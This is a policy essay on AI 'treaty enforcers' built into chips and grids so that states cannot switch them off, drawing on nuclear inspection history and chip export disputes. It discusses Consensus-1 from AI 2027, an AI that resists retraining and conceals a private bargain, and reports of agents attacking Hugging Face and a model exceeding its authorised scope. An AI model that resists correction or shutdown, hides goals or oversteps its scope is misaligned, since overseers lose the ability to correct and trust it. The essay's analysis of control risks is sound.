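An AI agent that obeys treaties in its own conduct isn't an enforcer either. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes agents that loyally follow the instructions of the people or bodies they work for, but refuse any action that would violate a designated treaty. If a ministry used such an agent for purchasing, it would refuse to order parts for a forbidden plant, but it wouldn't stop an official from ordering them by telephone. A government that relied on these agents for most of its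 work would need people or other software to carry out a violation, which would be inconvenient. But the paper deals with agents that states deploy themselves, so a state could also retire them.

A plain lock does impose consequences, but by a fixed rule. If the expected signal is missing, the machine stops, whether a soldier or a careless builder cut the cable. An AI enforcer would try to work out which of them did it.

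### Proposals for treaty-enforcing AI

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. One goal they mention is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

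One speculative proposal is for parties with different values to jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise, and then "empower those systems (e.g. with appropriate military capabilities)" to enforce it. This would address a commitment problem, since a government can promise to keep a treaty but can't stop its successors from breaking it.

They claim that a lasting institution is feasible but say little about how likely it is. The claim also assumes something demanding, that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers would agree to set up the institution and give it the power to defend itself. An enforcer inside one country's reactor, with that country's army outside, would be in a much weaker position.

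*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China race to build superhuman AI, describes how an AI enforcer could become hard to switch off. In the ending where the United States slows down, the two countries' AIs design a joint successor called Consensus-1, which puts enforcing the treaty ahead of any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Both countries then replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. Once most chips on both sides run it, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win "a tough civil war" against its own infrastructure.

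The scenario is a forecast, and an appendix includes a warning against reading it as a recommendation. In the ending without a slowdown, the AIs that design Consensus-1 have hidden goals, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone. Even in the better ending, the public treaty is a cover for a private bargain between the two AIs, which Consensus-1 also enforces and the Chinese AI conceals from its government.

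*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario on the AI Futures blog, describes the transition to Consensus-1, which must run on most of the world's AI chips. Making enough of the new chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, countries shut down about 90% of their AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. Inspectors from several nations sit in the data centres that stay open. So a system meant to replace enforcement by consent would begin with inspectors the host state could expel.

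Nobody has tested the mechanism these arguments and stories describe. *AI 2027* calls designing such a system "impossible today", because it requires a reliable way to give a superhuman AI the goals its makers intend.

### Four meanings of "switching off"

A host state could try to get rid of an enforcer in four ways, each with a parallel in the history of inspections.

| What the host does | Parallel | What would prevent it |
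|---|---|---|
| Cuts the power | The cameras at Yongbyon go off in April 2009 | The machine stops when the enforcer does |
| Takes the enforcer out of the control path | North Korea turns the cameras to the wall in 2002 | Nobody can separate the enforcer from the machine |
| Replaces or rewrites it | Iran rejects the most experienced inspectors in 2023 | No single party can authorise changes |
| Ignores its verdicts | North Korea leaves ElBaradei's letter unanswered in 2002 | The verdict itself stops something the host needs |

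An enforcer can be protected from one of these and still be vulnerable to another. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI's goals could survive almost any accident if people stored copies in many places. Copies in ten countries would survive a power cut in North Korea, but none of them could shut down a reactor after a technician had unplugged the cable connecting it to them.

Rewriting is a danger because software needs repairs, and anyone who can authorise a repair can also change the verdicts. A device can reject updates that lack the right cryptographic signature, but this protection is weaker against someone with physical access. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone replaces a chip's built-in software and disturbs its voltage just as it checks the signature. A chip without protection against this may accept the unauthorised code.

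An enforcer that only issues findings is the easiest to defeat, because the host can leave it running and ignore the findings. The IAEA's Board has been in that position for years.

### The argument in five claims

The case for an AI enforcer depends on these claims:

1. The infrastructure cannot run without the enforcer.
2. The host cannot separate the two.
3. Rebuilding takes longer than the host can bear.
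4. Consequences follow without a new political decision.
5. AI judgement adds something that a lock lacks.

If the claims about dependence, separation and rebuilding are all true, the host can remove the enforcer only by giving up the infrastructure. An expiring licence could achieve the same thing without AI, so the case for using AI depends on the claim about judgement.

### Dependence and separation

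Only some things can depend on an enforcer. A chip needs a continuous supply of electricity, data and permissions, and a designer can make any of these conditional on the enforcer's approval. Enriched uranium needs no such supply, so an enforcer could watch a can of it but couldn't disable the uranium if someone carried it away.

The host controls the land, the power lines and the soldiers, so its army could seize a data centre in an afternoon. But seizing it would not by itself make the chips compute. The host's engineers would have to get the machine running again, and whether they could depends on how tightly the enforcer is bound to it.

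Petrie and Aarne consider this problem for AI chips. A control added to a finished chip is quicker to introduce, but probably easier to detach. Spreading the control through the chip's own circuits makes it harder to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit, and a host state would want an audit to be sure that the control does only what the treaty allows. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the control in separate blocks with a published design, which gives up some of the protection that comes from spreading it out.

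*AI 2027* goes further by making the enforcer the only thing the chips can run. It describes a scenario in which one country breaks the treaty when 30% of the chips have been replaced. If each country has 100 units of computing power, the treaty-breaker commands 70 and has to fight the 30 treaty-bound units at home as well as the other country's 100.

The host can change this count by cutting the electricity to the 30 treaty-bound units. It would still have 70 units, but it would face only the 100 abroad. A plain lock would also have deprived the host of those 30 units. What the AI adds is 30 more units on the other side, and the host can remove them by cutting the power unless the AI can defend its supply. In the scenario it perhaps could, because by then AI also controls factories, robots and weapons.

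The scenario's replacement chips are also only "tamper-evident". They would have to be tamper-responsive to resist a government that had openly broken with the treaty.

### How long the control has to hold

An enforcer can serve two purposes. It can deny the host something the treaty forbids, such as a large AI training run, by stopping the machine that would do it. Or it can coerce the host by stopping something it needs for other reasons, such as its electricity. The two purposes need different tests:

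denial works if time to bypass or replace the control > time other states need to decide and act

coercion works if time to bypass or replace the control > time the host can do without the infrastructure

The host will bypass the control or build a substitute, whichever is quicker. A government that plans to leave could also prepare by training engineers on spare machines, building its own versions, or hiding some machines before the treaty starts.

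Supporters can reply that small reserves don't matter much. *AI 2027* estimates that a secret cluster with 5% of a country's former computing power could do AI research only about 5% as fast. It acknowledges that over a long period this would still favour the side that is better at smuggling, but it also predicts that a treaty-bound infrastructure would search for and expose hidden data centres.

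The reply works for computing, where a lock can still be useful if it fails on a small share of the chips, but not for enrichment, where it has to be almost perfect. As calculated earlier, a single cascade, about 0.7% of the centrifuges Iran had installed, could enrich enough of the country's 60% stock for one bomb in 39 days. The same share of 100,000 AI chips is about 745, and a state that freed that many would need more than three years to repeat the training of Llama 3 with them.

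### Automatic consequences and wrong verdicts

Some consequences already take effect without a new political decision. The snapback mechanism restored UN sanctions on Iran after 30 days because the Security Council didn't vote to keep them suspended. Governments started that countdown by filing a complaint, whereas an AI enforcer would start it based on its own assessment of the evidence.

An AI enforcer could act on its own only through the machines it controls. It could let a chip licence lapse, but freezing a bank account or stopping a tanker would need banks and navies to obey it, and governments could tell them not to. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving the system military power of its own. That would make its verdicts hard to ignore, but it would also make any mistakes far more dangerous.

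The main objection to removing the political decision is the risk of wrong verdicts. A slow board at least gives an innocent state time to explain itself. In this invented example, an AI judge has a 2% chance each year of wrongly condemning an honest state and a 10% chance of missing a real violation. The calculation covers 190 honest states, about as many as the IAEA had under safeguards in 2024, and assumes that the judges err independently.

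| Arrangement | Honest states stopped per year | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 3.8 | 10% |
| Two judges, and either can stop the machine | 7.5 | 1% |
| Two judges, who must agree to stop it | 0.08 | 19% |
| Three judges, deciding by majority | 0.2 | 2.8% |

Aarne and Petrie describe a hardware version of the arrangement in which either judge can stop the machine. Two rival blocs each build a processor to the same specification, everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. This keeps either bloc from exploiting a hidden flaw in its own processor, but a fault in either processor also locks the device. Both blocs would also have to trust the enclosure that protects the part comparing the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

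Finnveden and colleagues propose majority votes among AIs with slightly different backgrounds as a remedy for random changes in an AI's goals. Voting would also reduce random errors of judgement, but it would not help if the AIs shared a blind spot or if the host fed them all the same forged data.

An appeal could correct some mistakes. *Treaty-Following AI* considers writing special rules of interpretation into treaties and creating arbitral bodies, and an enforcer would probably need both. It would be hard to decide whether the machine should run during the appeal, because leaving it on gives a guilty state more time, while keeping it off deprives an innocent state of its use until the tribunal rules.

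### What judgement adds to a lock

Suppose the sensors on a machine go silent 100 times a year, 98 times because of faults and twice because of sabotage. A strict lock would stop the machine every time. An AI that classified 95% of each kind correctly would stop it about seven times, five of them because of faults. It would avoid about 93 of the lock's 98 unnecessary stops, but most of its own stops would still be mistakes, and it would miss one act of sabotage in 20.

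A simpler remedy achieves much of this. If technicians can repair nine faults in ten within ten days, a lock that waits ten days before acting would stop the machine for about ten faults a year instead of 98. It would also catch both acts of sabotage, but ten days late. In this example, the AI would make about five fewer wrong stops a year than this lock and act ten days sooner.

The host can also imitate a fault. When Russian monitoring stations stopped transmitting in 2019, an AI with the weather data could have noticed within hours that the timing was suspicious. But a government that knew how the AI reasoned could switch off a few stations at random every month, so that an outage on the important day looked ordinary.

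An AI enforcer that exercises judgement, unlike a lock, might acquire goals that its makers didn't intend and couldn't detect. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved this problem yet, though they think enough time and effort could produce a solution. In the later scenario, even the superhuman AIs that design Consensus-1 are "not entirely confident" that it has the goals they tried to give it. Whatever prevents a host state from switching off a sound enforcer would also prevent it from switching off a defective one.

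### Four cases

The table applies the five claims to two historical cases, with an AI enforcer added, and to two kinds of infrastructure that a future treaty might use.

| Claim | Yongbyon, 2002 | Iran's centrifuge plants, 2022 | Data centre with licensed chips | National power grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot run without the enforcer | True of the plants, false of the spent fuel | True of the machines, false of the uranium | True | Partly true |
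| The host cannot separate the two | False | Probably false | True for a time | False |
| Rebuilding takes too long | False | Probably false | True, unless the host makes its own chips | True only of the whole grid |
| No new decision is needed | True, but with little left to cut off | True, but against one side only | True | True only if governments accept harm to civilians |
| AI judgement adds something | False | True | True in some situations | True |

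If the Agreed Framework had put an AI enforcer into the control systems of the reactor and the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon in 1994, it would have kept both plants shut when North Korea announced on 12 December 2002 that it was lifting the freeze. But North Korea had built the plants itself, so its engineers could have torn out the foreign controls and wired in their own. This might not have delayed the reactor, which took about two months to restart anyway after they cut the first seals.

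The enforcer could have done nothing about the 8,000 spent fuel rods. They were in a pond, and North Korea needed only a crane and some shielded containers to move them. The IAEA would have learned little from an alarm, because its inspectors were still in the country and saw much of what happened.

Coercion would have failed as well, because North Korea had managed without the frozen plants for eight years and the foreign consortium had already suspended the fuel oil. The lock would have had to hold until October 2006 to keep the plutonium from North Korea until the first UN sanctions. If the lock had delayed North Korea by a year, the reprocessing that it said it had finished by April 2003 would have ended in April 2004. The lock would have caused all of that delay. AI judgement would have added nothing, since North Korea had announced its plans in writing.

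The reactors that the United States promised North Korea in 1994 would have been easier for an enforcer to control, because foreigners would have designed them and supplied their fuel. But dependence on imported fuel is already a fail-closed control without any AI, since the reactors would eventually shut down if deliveries stopped.

Suppose the 2015 nuclear deal had put an AI enforcer into the electronic drives that spin Iran's centrifuges at Natanz and into the machine tools of its rotor workshops. The machines would have stopped when Iran began removing cameras on 9 June 2022. In the workshops, this would have worked better than filming. The IAEA lost track of Iran's rotors because production could continue without cameras, whereas stopped machine tools would have made no new rotors to count.

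The improvement would have lasted until Iran fitted new controls or moved the work to machines without locks. Iran makes its own centrifuges, and a drive is a separate unit that technicians can replace, like the add-on controls that worry Petrie and Aarne. Iran would also have needed to unlock only a small fraction of its machines.

Deciding whether to stop the centrifuges would have been harder than stopping them. The United States had left the deal four years earlier, which would have made no difference to a plain lock. An AI that judged the whole deal might have concluded that Iran no longer owed the extra monitoring, and kept the centrifuges running. Or it might have penalised the United States first, but it would have needed some power over American sanctions to do so. An enforcer installed only in Iranian plants can act only against Iran, however fairly it judges.

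In 2021 an incident at Iran's Karaj workshop damaged the IAEA's equipment. If foreign saboteurs were responsible, a lock that stopped the workshop whenever its cameras failed would have helped them by halting its work. An AI might have recognised an attack from outside, but it would have had to judge with much of the evidence gone. Its judgement could have made the system fairer without making it harder for Iran to remove.

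The claims about dependence and separation are most plausible for a data centre with licensed chips. The enforcer can run in another country, where the host can't cut its power. If the host cuts the connection, the chips' licences expire.

Most of this comes from the lock, and much of the rest comes from the choice of default. If 30-day licences renewed automatically until the IAEA's Board voted to stop them, a state in Iran's position would have received 15 more renewals between the finding of June 2025 and the referral of September 2026. Requiring a satisfactory inspection report from the past month for every renewal would end the delay, and a clerk could apply that rule.

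An AI would be useful where the clerk's rule gives a bad result. If inspectors left a country because of bombing, as they left Iran in June 2025, the country would lose its data centres under the rule because someone had attacked it. An AI could also help with limits that can't be expressed as a number. Hardware can count the operations in a training run, but deciding whether the run is meant to produce a forbidden ability takes judgement.

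A host that makes its own advanced chips can still build new ones without locks, and a host whose allies have unlocked chips can rent them. Aarne and Petrie also warn that one bloc might build a deliberate flaw into the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict another bloc's chips. Giving an AI the keys would not remove this danger, because somebody has to build the AI. It would also make the enforcer an attractive target, because if someone knocked it offline, chips would begin to stop even in states that had kept the treaty.

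A national power grid looks like the ideal means of coercion, because no modern government can do without electricity for long. Control centres use software to balance supply and demand, and an AI enforcer could run inside that software.

But people can run much of a grid without it. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the utilities restored it within hours, partly by sending crews to operate substations by hand. A country can also split its grid into smaller areas, each with its own power stations. Service would be worse, but a government could give priority to the army and its weapons plants. A host's own technicians can easily reach and replace equipment in thousands of substations, one site at a time.

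The people who couldn't get priority for power would suffer most. Hospitals, water pumps and home heating depend on the grid, and the patients and households who use them didn't break the treaty. Governments that foresaw this would probably refuse to make blackouts automatic, so enforcement would again depend on a political decision.

AI judgement would be more useful here than in any of the other cases, because storms, falling trees and worn-out transformers often interrupt grids, and a lock that blacked out a city whenever a sensor stopped transmitting would be intolerable. An AI could also cut off only the factory or data centre that was breaking the treaty. This might work against a large data centre until the owner installed its own turbines. But a few hundred centrifuges could run on a diesel generator, and the new enrichment building at Yongbyon already has backup generators. If the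 enforcer spared hospitals, the host could connect the enrichment plant to the same line as a hospital.

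## Would states accept an enforcer they could not stop?

Iran accepted the cameras of the 2015 nuclear deal knowing that it could take them down, and in 2022 it did. A government that buys locked chips cannot remove the lock later. Its consent matters mainly before the chips arrive, so it has good reason to examine the offer closely and perhaps refuse. Making a control harder to remove may only lead states to refuse when they are asked to sign the treaty, rather than later when they want to break it.

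No state has had to decide whether to accept an AI enforcer, but China has faced a related choice about whether to buy chips that it suspected of containing an off-switch.

### China and the H20

Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most large AI models, designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market and made it weak enough to comply with American export rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in mid-July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely was mature. The regulator also mentioned American lawmakers who wanted tracking on exported chips. Nvidia denied that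 its chips had any backdoor.

Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had meanwhile been sending companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. The notices were not an outright ban, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). They were still effective, and Nvidia stopped production. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported that about 700,000 chips were left without a buyer.

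China may have had other motives. The H20 competed with similar chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon, as Advisor Perspectives noted, so a security scare also helped domestic industry. The emphasis on government work suggests that the security worry was at least partly real. Either way, China could refuse the H20 because it had chips of its own, and a country without them would have found it much harder to act on the same suspicion.

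The dispute is only a partial test of how states would react to a treaty enforcer, because China suspected that its main rival held a secret switch, whereas a treaty would create a known one under agreed rules. But the dispute does show that a denial does little to reassure a suspicious state. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and they warn that reviewers might not find such a flaw in a finished design. They think sufficiently suspicious states may accept only a new design that all sides develop together, with a justification for every choice. Nvidia could not offer China such a process for a chip it had already made.

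### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025 Nvidia made a general case against off-switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Medical scanners, air traffic systems and self-driving cars use its processors, and the company said a built-in way to disable them would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of 1993 that gave the government a backdoor. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and its existence damaged trust in the systems that used it. Nvidia accepts features like remote wipe on a phone, because the user controls them.

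Nvidia had a commercial interest in this position, since it was trying to sell the H20 in a country that suspected the chip contained a switch. Parts of its objection also apply less strongly to the designs described earlier. Petrie's off-switch would not be secret, would have thousands of separate blocks, and would split the signing keys among several holders. It would also go into data centre chips, so a hospital's scanner would not need one.

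The objection about user control is harder to answer. Nvidia calls a kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control", and a treaty enforcer has to be beyond the user's control or the host state can turn it off. A state that found a weakness in its own locked chips therefore could not fix it without the consent of others, and until they agreed it would have to hope that nobody else had found the same weakness.

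### What Congress is considering

The Chip Security Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in May 2025, would require a way to establish where advanced chips are. Site inspections and sworn statements from companies would count, as would a signal that reports the chip's position when it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user. The Act would not put off-switches into American chips, though it is sometimes discussed as if it would. If a chip turned up in Shanghai, the Act would help officials find out, but the chip would keep running, which makes the control fail-open in the terms used earlier.

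The bill had not become law by early December 2026:

- The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed it, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.
- By 11 November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, and the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).
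- On 3 December Congress was still considering it with several other chip bills. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of them would pass, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

Much of the new support comes from a smuggling scandal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that computers with the company's chips had been smuggled into China. Nvidia had tried to check its shipments to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore under criminal investigation, but Megaspeed blocked some of the checks. Huang said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed was keeping some of the boxes from its inspectors, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia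 then stopped selling to Megaspeed, but it could do little else because Megaspeed already had the boxes.

Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require some foreign cloud companies to run Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* pointed out.

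A fail-closed law may be the next step. Bill Foster, one of the Act's two original sponsors, plans to propose in 2027 that advanced chips need a licence to operate, which each chip would have to verify before connecting. Foreign buyers would then face roughly what the Chinese regulator had alleged, a way for the United States to disable their chips. They might accept this if they had nowhere else to buy, so a seller with a near-monopoly can get consent to a lock without a treaty. But every such demand gives buyers a reason to support a supplier of their own, and once they have one, the seller loses this leverage. None of this shows whether the United States would accept a lock on its own chips that China could help to operate.

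### A right to leave without the means to

A draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the research institute MIRI, proposes much the same arrangement. Training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside a monitored facility.

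The withdrawal clause in If Anyone Builds It, Article XV, begins almost like Article X of the NPT, but it requires 12 months' notice instead of three. During those months, the departing state must also help the treaty's inspection agency certify that the state will be unable to build or run the banned systems after it leaves. It must place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under control that the agency approves, or make them permanently inoperable.

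A rough calculation shows why the drafters want the hardware. Suppose each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work half the time. Reaching 10²⁴ operations would then take

16 chips: 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 125 million seconds, or about four years

100,000 chips: 10²⁴ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) = 20,000 seconds, or under six hours

A state that left with 100,000 working chips could exceed the limit on its first day outside the treaty. The NPT has no rule against a withdrawing state keeping its reactors and centrifuges. Goldschmidt's proposal for safeguards that continue after withdrawal is an attempt to fix that.

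Leaving would not end the threat of force either. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It* allows "Protective Actions" against any state, whether or not it is a party, if there is credible evidence that the state is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military attack. They are a last resort, and other measures such as sanctions must come first except in emergencies. The attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and it may not use the attack to change a regime or take territory. An Executive Council reviews each action.

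A state may leave the organisation and escape the inspections and the duty to cooperate, but it must give up its large computers and in practice remains under the ban. Supporters can reply that this is intended. They believe superintelligence built in one country could kill people in every country, so a normal right to leave would let any government put everyone else at risk on a year's notice.

The nuclear cases help show a weakness in the clause. It makes the draft reward partial exit over withdrawal even more strongly than the NPT does. A state that leaves lawfully loses its chips within a year, while one that stays but closes its data centres to inspectors and disputes what the treaty requires keeps its chips for as long as it can hold off the other states.

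If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII* covers part of this gap. If the agency decides it can no longer verify what a group of chips is doing, the chips must be turned off, and inspectors or another approved method must continuously confirm that they stay off. The article lists controls built into chips as a possible method of verification, but it doesn't provide a remote switch. Unless the chips have a lock, someone in the host state has to turn them off, and the host has to let inspectors in. Without built-in controls, the treaty has little between asking the host to comply and imposing the penalties in Article XII.

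Penalties would then run into the problem Iran poses today. Shutting out inspectors is not in itself credible evidence that a state is building superintelligence, and the other parties would have to infer its motive. Force would also be legally difficult to justify. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and stretches it to cover pre-emptive attacks on data centres. Under Article 103 the Charter prevails over any other treaty, so the parties cannot simply agree to a wider right. They promise not to treat a protective action as provocation, but a state that has left would not be bound by that promise, and it may have nuclear weapons.

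### Who would hold the keys

Governments may be more willing to accept an enforcement mechanism that no rival can control alone. Aarne and Petrie describe agreements in which chips enforce a common set of rules that the parties can update. An update would need the consent of several approvers, to protect against abuse by any one of them, or of a supermajority. Updates would expire, so that nobody could refuse new rules and run on old ones indefinitely. The parties could extend the expiry date when they disagreed, and a baseline ruleset would serve as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights. The agreements could also include rules about how future rules may change.

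Cryptography can build such voting rules into the chip itself. The chip might accept an update only if, say, four of five governments have signed it, so three governments acting together could not authorize one. Requiring more signatures makes abuse harder but also makes it easier for a few governments to block updates. In this invented example, each government independently objects to 10% of updates.

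| Signatures needed | Governments that can block an update | Governments that must collude to impose one | Updates that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 | 59% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 92% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 99% |

Real objections would be correlated. If three of the five were allies, a three-signature rule would give them complete control, and the other two would be wise not to join. With only two powers, there is no useful majority. Scher and colleagues would begin with an Executive Council of the United States and China, because the agreement depends on those two, and add other members later.

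It matters just as much what the chips do when the holders of the keys disagree.

| If the parties cannot agree | A violator acting alone | A hostile rival acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chips keep running | Can block its own shutdown | Cannot stop an honest state |
| Chips stop when their permission expires | Cannot block its own shutdown | Can stop an honest state |
| Chips fall back to the baseline | Keeps only baseline use | Can reduce an honest state to baseline use |

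If chips keep running when an approver refuses to sign, the arrangement resembles the UN Security Council, where one veto protects an offender. If they stop, it resembles the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, where a veto helped to restore the penalty. Any approver could then shut down everyone else's chips by refusing to sign. Taking the vote away from the accused state works with five parties but not with two, because the accuser would then decide alone.

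One way to deter a government from refusing to renew the permission is to have a single permission cover every state's chips, so that refusing also stops its own. This works between states that need their chips equally. It fails if one of them has secretly built a reserve of unlocked chips or would lose less from a shutdown.

The baseline is probably the default most governments could accept, because a state that expects disputes would know in advance the worst a rival could do to it through the lock. How reassuring this is depends on what the baseline allows, so the baseline would be among the hardest things to negotiate.

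### When staying in pays

Aarne and Petrie also model whether states would remain in such an agreement, comparing agreements that only verify what chips do with agreements that build the rules into the chips. They find that both kinds could be stable under reasonable assumptions. They acknowledge that the model is simplistic about what states want and allows only two choices and two outcomes.

A much simpler calculation, with invented values, is enough to show how staying in differs from joining. Suppose a government values life without any treaty at 50 and life under a fair, working treaty at 60. Being wrongly stopped by the enforcer is worth only 10. A successful break with the treaty is worth 100 and a failed one nothing. If q is the chance of being wrongly stopped and p is the chance that a break succeeds, then

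the state stays in if 60 × (1 − q) + 10 × q > 100 × p

the state is better off with the treaty than without it if 60 × (1 − q) + 10 × q > 50

The second condition holds as long as q is below 20%.

| Enforcement | Chance of being wrongly stopped (q) | Chance that a break succeeds (p) | Value of staying | Value of breaking away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | 2% | 70% | 59 | 70 |
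| Strong lock, few errors | 10% | 20% | 55 | 20 |
| Stronger lock, many errors | 50% | 5% | 35 | 5 |

With inspectors alone, the state willingly signs the treaty and later breaks it. With a strong lock that rarely errs, it signs and stays. The stronger but error-prone lock would also keep the state in the treaty, because breaking it is worth only 5 and staying is worth 35. But the state had 50 with no treaty, so a government that foresaw this would never sign. A model that includes only the decision to leave would count this last agreement as a success.

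The result depends heavily on the value of 50 assigned to a world without a treaty. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% risk of human extinction as unacceptable, and a government that shared their view might value that world at 20, in which case it would accept the error-prone lock too. A government that thinks superintelligence is decades away, or expects to win the race, will put the figure far higher. Better engineering can reduce p and perhaps q, but governments would still disagree about this value.

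The calculation also leaves out the rival. A state gains much less from staying in an agreement if it expects the other side to break out first, and a reliable enforcer that neither side can stop reduces that fear. This is the best reason for a great power to accept one. It gives up the freedom to break out, which it might have used, in return for the same restraint on a competitor it doesn't trust.

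### The enforcer that nobody can correct

So far, "wrongly stopped" has meant an isolated bad verdict. An AI enforcer could also go wrong more fundamentally, by pursuing a goal its makers didn't intend. Anyone who noticed would want to turn it off, but its makers would have spent years making that hard.

An enforcer that a state could not stop would have to withstand an army, an intelligence service and thousands of engineers with physical access to the machines. The people responsible for repairing it would usually have far fewer resources. A system that can keep out a determined state can also keep them out, unless they have privileged access. If they do, the host state will try to steal that access first.

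Scher and colleagues explain why mistaken goals are a serious possibility. Developers train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers, but nobody can set those numbers by hand to give the system a chosen goal, or say with certainty how it would act in a situation unlike its training. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to prevent this. People can also talk models into producing what they are supposed to refuse, and a host state would have plenty of time to try.

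Events in 2026 gave the worry more weight. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July, but the company realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

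Neither system was a treaty enforcer, and an enforcer could be much narrower, with no tools beyond a few sensors and the power to withhold a licence, which would limit the damage it could do. But an AI that judges whether a government is cheating needs broad knowledge and has to cope with people trying to deceive it, so it could not be very simple. In both cases, OpenAI also owned the machines and could contain the agents and hold back the model without asking anyone. Governments would have no such remedy against an enforcer they could not stop.

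The governments most willing to accept a severe lock are those that most fear AI systems humans cannot control, so they should also be the most reluctant to put such a system in charge of it. The limits that Scher and colleagues propose would also make the enforcer awkward to build. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the maximum their agreement would allow. The parties would have to use an AI that already existed or exempt the enforcer from the treaty's limits.

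### A switch that takes several hands

Defenders of an AI enforcer can answer that it only has to resist shutdown by a single state. The parties could share control of the off switch, for example by giving each of five governments one key and requiring any four keys to turn the system off. The host state, with only one key, could not stop the enforcer by itself. Four governments could still shut it down if it malfunctioned, so nobody would have to design a machine that disobeys everyone.

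This works well against a fault that threatens all the parties. If the enforcer began to stop chips at random around the world, every government would have reason to turn its key. Most errors would harm some parties more than others. Suppose the enforcer wrongly concludes that China has broken the treaty and halts a third of China's data centres. If the United States holds a necessary key, it has to decide whether to help restart its rival's computers, and it might sincerely believe the verdict is right. Any wrong verdict is likely to benefit some of the parties, and they are the least likely to turn their keys.

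Deadlock could last a long time. The IAEA's Board took almost 15 months to refer Iran to the Security Council, even though that vote didn't require any great power to give up an advantage. A dangerous fault in an enforcer might need a response within days. The parties could shorten the delay by requiring fewer keys to stop the enforcer, but if two of five were enough, a host state that held one would need only one ally to escape enforcement.

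Another possibility is an enforcer whose mandate expires unless the parties renew it. If renewal must be unanimous, any party can again stop the enforcer by waiting for the expiry date and refusing to renew. If a majority is enough, the minority faces an enforcer it cannot stop. No voting rule avoids this problem, because the system must either keep running or stop when the parties disagree, and whoever prefers that result has an incentive to keep the disagreement going.

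It would help to separate the AI from the lock. Any party could have the right to suspend the AI's judgement immediately, without the others' consent, while the licences continued under a fixed rule, such as the monthly inspection report described earlier. A state would then gain little by suspending the AI, because the fixed rule would still apply to it and might be stricter. If the AI had wrongly ruled against a state, that state could set the ruling aside at once, provided it was willing to let inspectors in.

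The drawback is that the AI's judgement would be missing in some of the cases where it is most useful. If a country had lost its inspectors because another state was bombing it, the attacker could suspend the AI, and the fixed rule would then shut down the victim's data centres. The parties could try to prevent this by barring a state that is using force from suspending the AI, but somebody would then have to judge who had attacked whom.
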